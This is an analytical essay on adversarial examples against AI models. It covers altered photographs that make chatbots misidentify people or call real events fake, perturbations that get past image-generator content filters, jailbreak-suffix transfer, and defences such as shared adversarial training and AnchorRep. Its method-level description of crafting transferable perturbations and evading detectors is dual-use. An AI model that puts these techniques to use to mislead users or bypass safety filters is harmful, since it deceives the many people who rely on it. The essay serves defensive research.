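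Personal data could also help an attacker decide whom to target. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed adversarial schedules in the reward task and the key-pressing task. They classed 36% of people as resistant and reported that a small model of a person's earlier choices predicted susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. Some of that correlation may be automatic if susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, since people who start further from the target have more room to move. If the prediction holds up, an attacker could use one fixed schedule and skip the people likely to resist it. If an average shift of 20 points came entirely from the other 64%, those people would shift by about 31 points on average. Skipping resistant people would save effort and leave fewer people who might notice the attempt, but it would not sway anyone new.

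## Many people behind one model, and how reusable attacks are countered

A message sent to millions of people, whether generic or personal, still has to persuade each of them. When many people ask the same model questions, an attacker can influence them through the model instead. An altered photograph can change what the model tells everyone who asks about it, without changing how any of them see the photograph themselves. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for September. If one in 10,000 of them asked about the same picture, a single attacker would influence the answers that 120,000 people received.

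### False answers about real pictures

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* tests this route on six widely used models. The attacker chooses the picture that people will see and a target, which is a second picture or a phrase. Starting from the first picture, the attacker adjusts the pixels to

maximise Σ similarity( embedding of the altered picture, embedding of the target )

where the sum runs over several public CLIP models. In most tests, no pixel value changes by more than 8 brightness steps out of 255. The attacker then relies on transfer to the commercial models. The computation is specific to one picture, but the finished file works for anyone who shows it to a model.

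Safety training doesn't prevent this attack, because the model breaks no rule by giving a reasonable answer about the wrong picture. But because the model still answers reasonably, the attack is limited. No target image would make a model with access to the news say that a living person died today. An attacker who also chooses the question can get around this limit. The researchers altered an image of a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire so that a chatbot would process it as a photograph of a particular billionaire, then asked the chatbot who it was. The chatbot gave his name, which would lead a reader of the headline to conclude that he had died.

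The team describes four kinds of harm:

| Harm | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and unsafe advice | Six models judged eight altered photographs of historical events, five times each | They answered "fake" 37.5% to 100% of the time |
| Damage to reputations | Four models identified the people in 90 altered photographs of ten public figures | They failed to name the right person 84% to 96% of the time, and named the attacker's choice 22% to 54% of the time |
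| Evasion of content filters | Three image generators that had refused ten explicit pictures received 100 altered versions | They accepted 70% to 100%, depending on the model and the target |
| Manipulated shopping advice | Models chose between a $50 watch and a $440 watch | All of them switched to the cheaper watch once its picture matched a luxury brand |

The figure for the first test is hard to interpret because the paper describes success both as calling the event fake and as calling the picture fake. Calling the picture fake is partly right, since someone had altered it. In the second test, a model that named nobody would also count as failing to name the right person. The watch result is a single example. The researchers chose suitable pictures and targets by hand, so an arbitrary picture might work less often. But a real attacker could test many versions in private and publish only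 one that works. The tests measured the models' answers but didn't measure what people believed after seeing them.

The attack was weaker on pictures with prominent text, such as medicine packets, which needed changes of up to 32 steps. A long answer could also reveal the attack by mentioning something that isn't in the picture. Looking the picture up online may not help, because the altered pictures also misled image search on Google, Yandex and Bing.

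### When ten models fail together

The number of people an attack reaches depends on how many models it fools. Suppose ten models each fail on half of all attacks. An attack then fools five models on average, whether or not the models fail on the same attacks. But the probability that an attack fools all ten is about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰) if the models fail independently, and 50% if they fail on exactly the same attacks.

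The truth probably lies in between, if only because some attacks are better than others. Suppose half of all attacks are strong and fool each model 80% of the time, while the rest are weak and fool each model 20% of the time. An attack still fools five of the ten models on average, but all ten now fail together 5.4% of the time.

| How the failures are related | Average number of models fooled | One attack fools all ten | At least one of five attacks fools all ten |
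|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Strong and weak attacks | 5 | 5.4% | 24% |
| Same attacks fool every model | 5 | 50% | 97% |

Models that tend to fail together also tend to succeed together, so an attack is more likely to fool none of them. This offers little protection if the attacker can test attacks beforehand and discard the ones that fail.

The middle row also shows why correlated failure is hard to interpret, since its models have nothing in common except the attacks they face. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this point about ordinary test questions. Two models that both do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones will agree more often than their overall accuracy predicts, even without any real dependence between them. How much excess agreement researchers find therefore depends on how they define independence.

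A simple formula expresses correlation as a loss of numbers. If the errors of N forecasters are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, then averaging their forecasts is only as useful as averaging those of

N / ( 1 + (N − 1)ρ )

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same language model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone. The margin of error was about 5 points, so the market did not clearly do worse, but there was no sign of a benefit from having ten. Everyone who uses the same chatbot is in a similar position, since they are all consulting copies of one model.

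### Training networks to resist universal perturbations

"Universal Adversarial Perturbations", the 2017 paper that introduced these attacks, also tested whether training a network on perturbed images would protect it. The researchers made ten perturbations for the network VGG-F, added one of them to each of about half the training images, and trained the network for five more passes. A new universal perturbation made for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

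*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2019) suggests that the network learns to resist the particular perturbations in the training set. An attacker can then find a different perturbation. Computing new perturbations throughout training would be better, but a good universal perturbation needs many images and takes too long to recompute at every step.

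Their solution starts from an ordering of three losses:

loss on clean images ≤ loss under the worst universal perturbation ≤ loss when each image gets its own worst perturbation

For example, take two images and two perturbations. The first perturbation raises the loss to 3 on the first image and 0.2 on the second, and the second perturbation does the reverse. An attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image gets an average loss of 3, while one who must use the same perturbation for both gets only 1.6.

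Standard adversarial training trains a network against the stronger attacker, who chooses a separate perturbation for each image. This also protects against universal perturbations, but it gives more protection than the network needs, which lowers accuracy on clean images. In shared adversarial training, the developer splits each training batch into groups and computes one perturbation per group. A group size of 1 is the same as standard adversarial training, and larger groups bring the attack closer to a universal one with almost no extra computation. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 189 seconds with either standard or shared adversarial training, compared with more than 3,000 seconds for two earlier defences against universal perturbations.

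Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness as the smallest change per pixel value at which a universal perturbation raised the error rate to 75%. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 93% accuracy, robustness was 14.9 brightness steps. Shared adversarial training in groups of 64 raised it to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, or to 44.1 if accuracy could fall to 90%. On 200 ImageNet classes, robustness rose from 8.4 to 25.6 steps while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%. A perturbation of 25.6 steps is clearly visible.

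The clearest comparison comes from networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, pedestrian and so on. The attacker tries to make the network output the labels of a different scene. The table gives the smallest change, in brightness steps, that produced those labels on 95% of pixels.

| Training | Perturbation made for one image | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 3 | 19.9 |
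| Standard adversarial | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared adversarial | 5.9 | 111.7 |

The two adversarially trained networks were about equally accurate on clean images, so the difference between them comes from what each learned to resist. These are the smallest changes the team found, and a better search might find smaller ones.

A perturbation made for a single image can add parts of the target scene and also erase parts of the original, for example by fading the edge of a windowsill. A universal perturbation can't reliably erase anything, because darkening a spot may remove an edge in one picture and create one in another. It has to add patterns strong enough to override whatever the picture shows. A perturbation shared by a group of images has the same limitation, so training on shared perturbations mainly teaches the network to ignore added patterns. Because this training includes fewer erased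 details, the network remains more vulnerable to perturbations made for a single image.

In the study of attacks on chatbots, each altered photograph had its own perturbation. Shared adversarial training would therefore be a poor defense against those attacks, even if developers could apply it to models of that size.

### What reuse gives each side

Reuse saves the attacker work, but a recurring pattern is also something the defender can learn to recognise.

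A defender who knows the pattern v can test for it by multiplying each pixel value of an incoming picture by the matching value of v and adding up the results. If v changes each of 196,608 values by 10 steps up or down, adding it to a picture raises this total by about 19.7 million. The test works less well on new patterns, because two universal perturbations can be nearly perpendicular. Judging by those made for GoogLeNet in 2017, a second perturbation of the same length would raise the total by at most 2 million, which may be hard to tell apart from the normal variation between pictures.

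Other researchers have added networks that learn to reject pictures containing universal perturbations, or to remove the perturbations before classification. Mummadi and colleagues object that these defences assume an attacker who doesn't know about them. An attacker who knew about them could design a perturbation to fool both the classifier and the detector.

A service could counter the reuse of a finished picture by keeping a list of known altered files. It would have to recognise inexact copies as well as exact duplicates, because *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that even a screenshot of an altered picture is enough to mislead image search. Reliable matching would protect all of the service's users at once, but users of rival services would stay exposed unless the companies shared their lists. People who had already received a false answer would also need a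 correction. The paper proposes ways to spread retractions, as well as limits on how widely platforms circulate models' answers.

An attacker can respond to a defence by making another version of the attack. If the defence stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 45 versions has a 90% chance that at least one gets through. The attacker can then use that version on everyone. A defence that looks strong on average may therefore delay a patient attacker only slightly, unless it also makes testing difficult.

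Models may be able to help detect altered pictures. Several models described an original picture and its altered copy as showing different people, but correctly picked the noisy copy when the researchers asked which one had been manipulated. They had the original for comparison, which a user normally would not. The researchers also suggest cryptographic checks that tie a photograph to the camera that took it. These checks would not depend on recognising any pattern, but they would help only if so many genuine pictures carried this proof that a picture without it looked suspicious.

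### Making one model unlike the others

A developer can try to make a model respond differently from the models that attackers practise on, instead of looking for the attack. *AnchorRep* does this to counter suffixes that make language models comply with harmful requests. The developer chooses a second model as an "anchor" and trains a small add-on for the defended model to reduce the CKA similarity between the two models' representations of harmful prompts. Other parts of the loss encourage refusals and keep the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the originals. Training takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics card and needs 30 harmful prompts but no examples of attacks.

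The researchers tested five defended models on 2,000 prompts with suffixes made on 20 models. The defence cut the attacks' success rate on Mistral from about 36% to 1%, and the rate on all five models was between 0% and 1.1%. Most of the improvement was on Mistral because the other four models already resisted most of the attacks. The rate on Llama 3 was only 2.5% before the defence. The defence also made Mistral refuse more harmless requests that sound harmful, by about 4 percentage points. Some rival defences did more damage, and one made Llama 3 give garbled answers to 77% of such requests.

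Pushing the models apart may not be what stops the attacks. When the researchers removed that part of the loss, transferred attacks on Mistral still failed, but the rate of unnecessary refusals rose by 32 points. Training towards refusal seems enough to block these attacks, while pushing the model away from the anchor limits the side effects. The link between similarity and transfer is also inconsistent. Within a family, greater similarity went with more transfer (a rank correlation of 0.91), but between families the correlation was −0.34. If similarity alone drove transfer, both correlations should be positive.

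Some attacks made directly on the defended models still worked. On the two largest models, attacks that changed the embeddings instead of the words succeeded 40% to 88% of the time. An attack that rewords the request succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3, down from 50% before the defence. The researchers defended one model at a time, so the tests don't show whether several defended models would still share weaknesses.

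### Whether using different models helps

If no defence is reliable, it might help for people to use a variety of models, since an attack that works on one does not always work on another. In earlier experiments, attacks transferred little between some driving planners, and hidden instructions made on one Qwen model mostly failed on models from other companies. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the same eight photographs misled a Gemini model 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 37.5% of the time. In one test with a medicine that is dangerous in pregnancy, five models answered that it was safe, but Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it and gave a warning. Differences in policy can also help. Claude and GPT models refused to identify people in pictures, so they could not name the wrong person.

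Diversity also need not reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. It also describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation using it and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would.

But the models people use may not be very diverse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes,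 but accurate models made similar mistakes even when their companies and designs differed. As models become more accurate, they could therefore become less diverse.

Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so models can be expected to agree on them more often than if they chose at random. The team's hiring simulation calls for the same caution. In it, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had decided independently. But all the firms were filling the same job, and some applicants were presumably less suited to it, so even firms that judged applicants perfectly would all have rejected the same 75%.

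These were ordinary errors, not responses to attacks, and two models can share a tendency to make the same errors without sharing a vulnerability to the same attacks, or the reverse. The photographs labelled "fake" are more direct evidence. For seven of the eight, each of the six models gave the wrong answer at least once in five tries. Someone who asked several models would often have seen them disagree, which is a useful warning. But most people ask only one model, so variety protects them only by reducing how many of them a given attack reaches.

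Using one model to check another has similar limits. When Kim and colleagues used a language model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake. A checker from another company may still catch many errors, but probably fewer than its accuracy suggests.

### The counterpart for people

People differ in how they see some pictures, as the Coffer illusion shows, but they can't change their visual system to protect themselves. They can choose whom to ask, so the closest counterpart to a variety of models is a population whose members form their opinions from different sources.

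*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions that had since been resolved. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the earlier formula the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. For people, Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. A very large crowd of people would then be worth 3 to 10 independent forecasters, compared with 1.3 for an equally large collection of models this correlated.

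The comparison is rough because cautious forecasts produce correlated errors even when forecasters work independently. For example, two forecasters who always answer 50% have identical errors on every question. The human figures also come from other research. Still, the models seem to add little variety to one another, and people who rely on them could become less varied in their own forecasts.

Suppose a large group votes on whether a photograph is genuine. Those who judge for themselves are right 80% of the time, and the rest repeat the wrong answer of a model that the photograph has fooled. If 30% follow the model, 56% of the group still votes correctly, but if 40% follow it, only 48% does. The majority becomes wrong once more than 37.5% follow the model, and adding more people in the same proportions does not change this threshold.

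Spiro also checked whether people had begun to follow models, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but this was because both tended towards the truth. After allowing for that, the remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the models and have little reason to copy them, whereas someone who asks a chatbot whether a photograph is genuine often has no opinion of their own.
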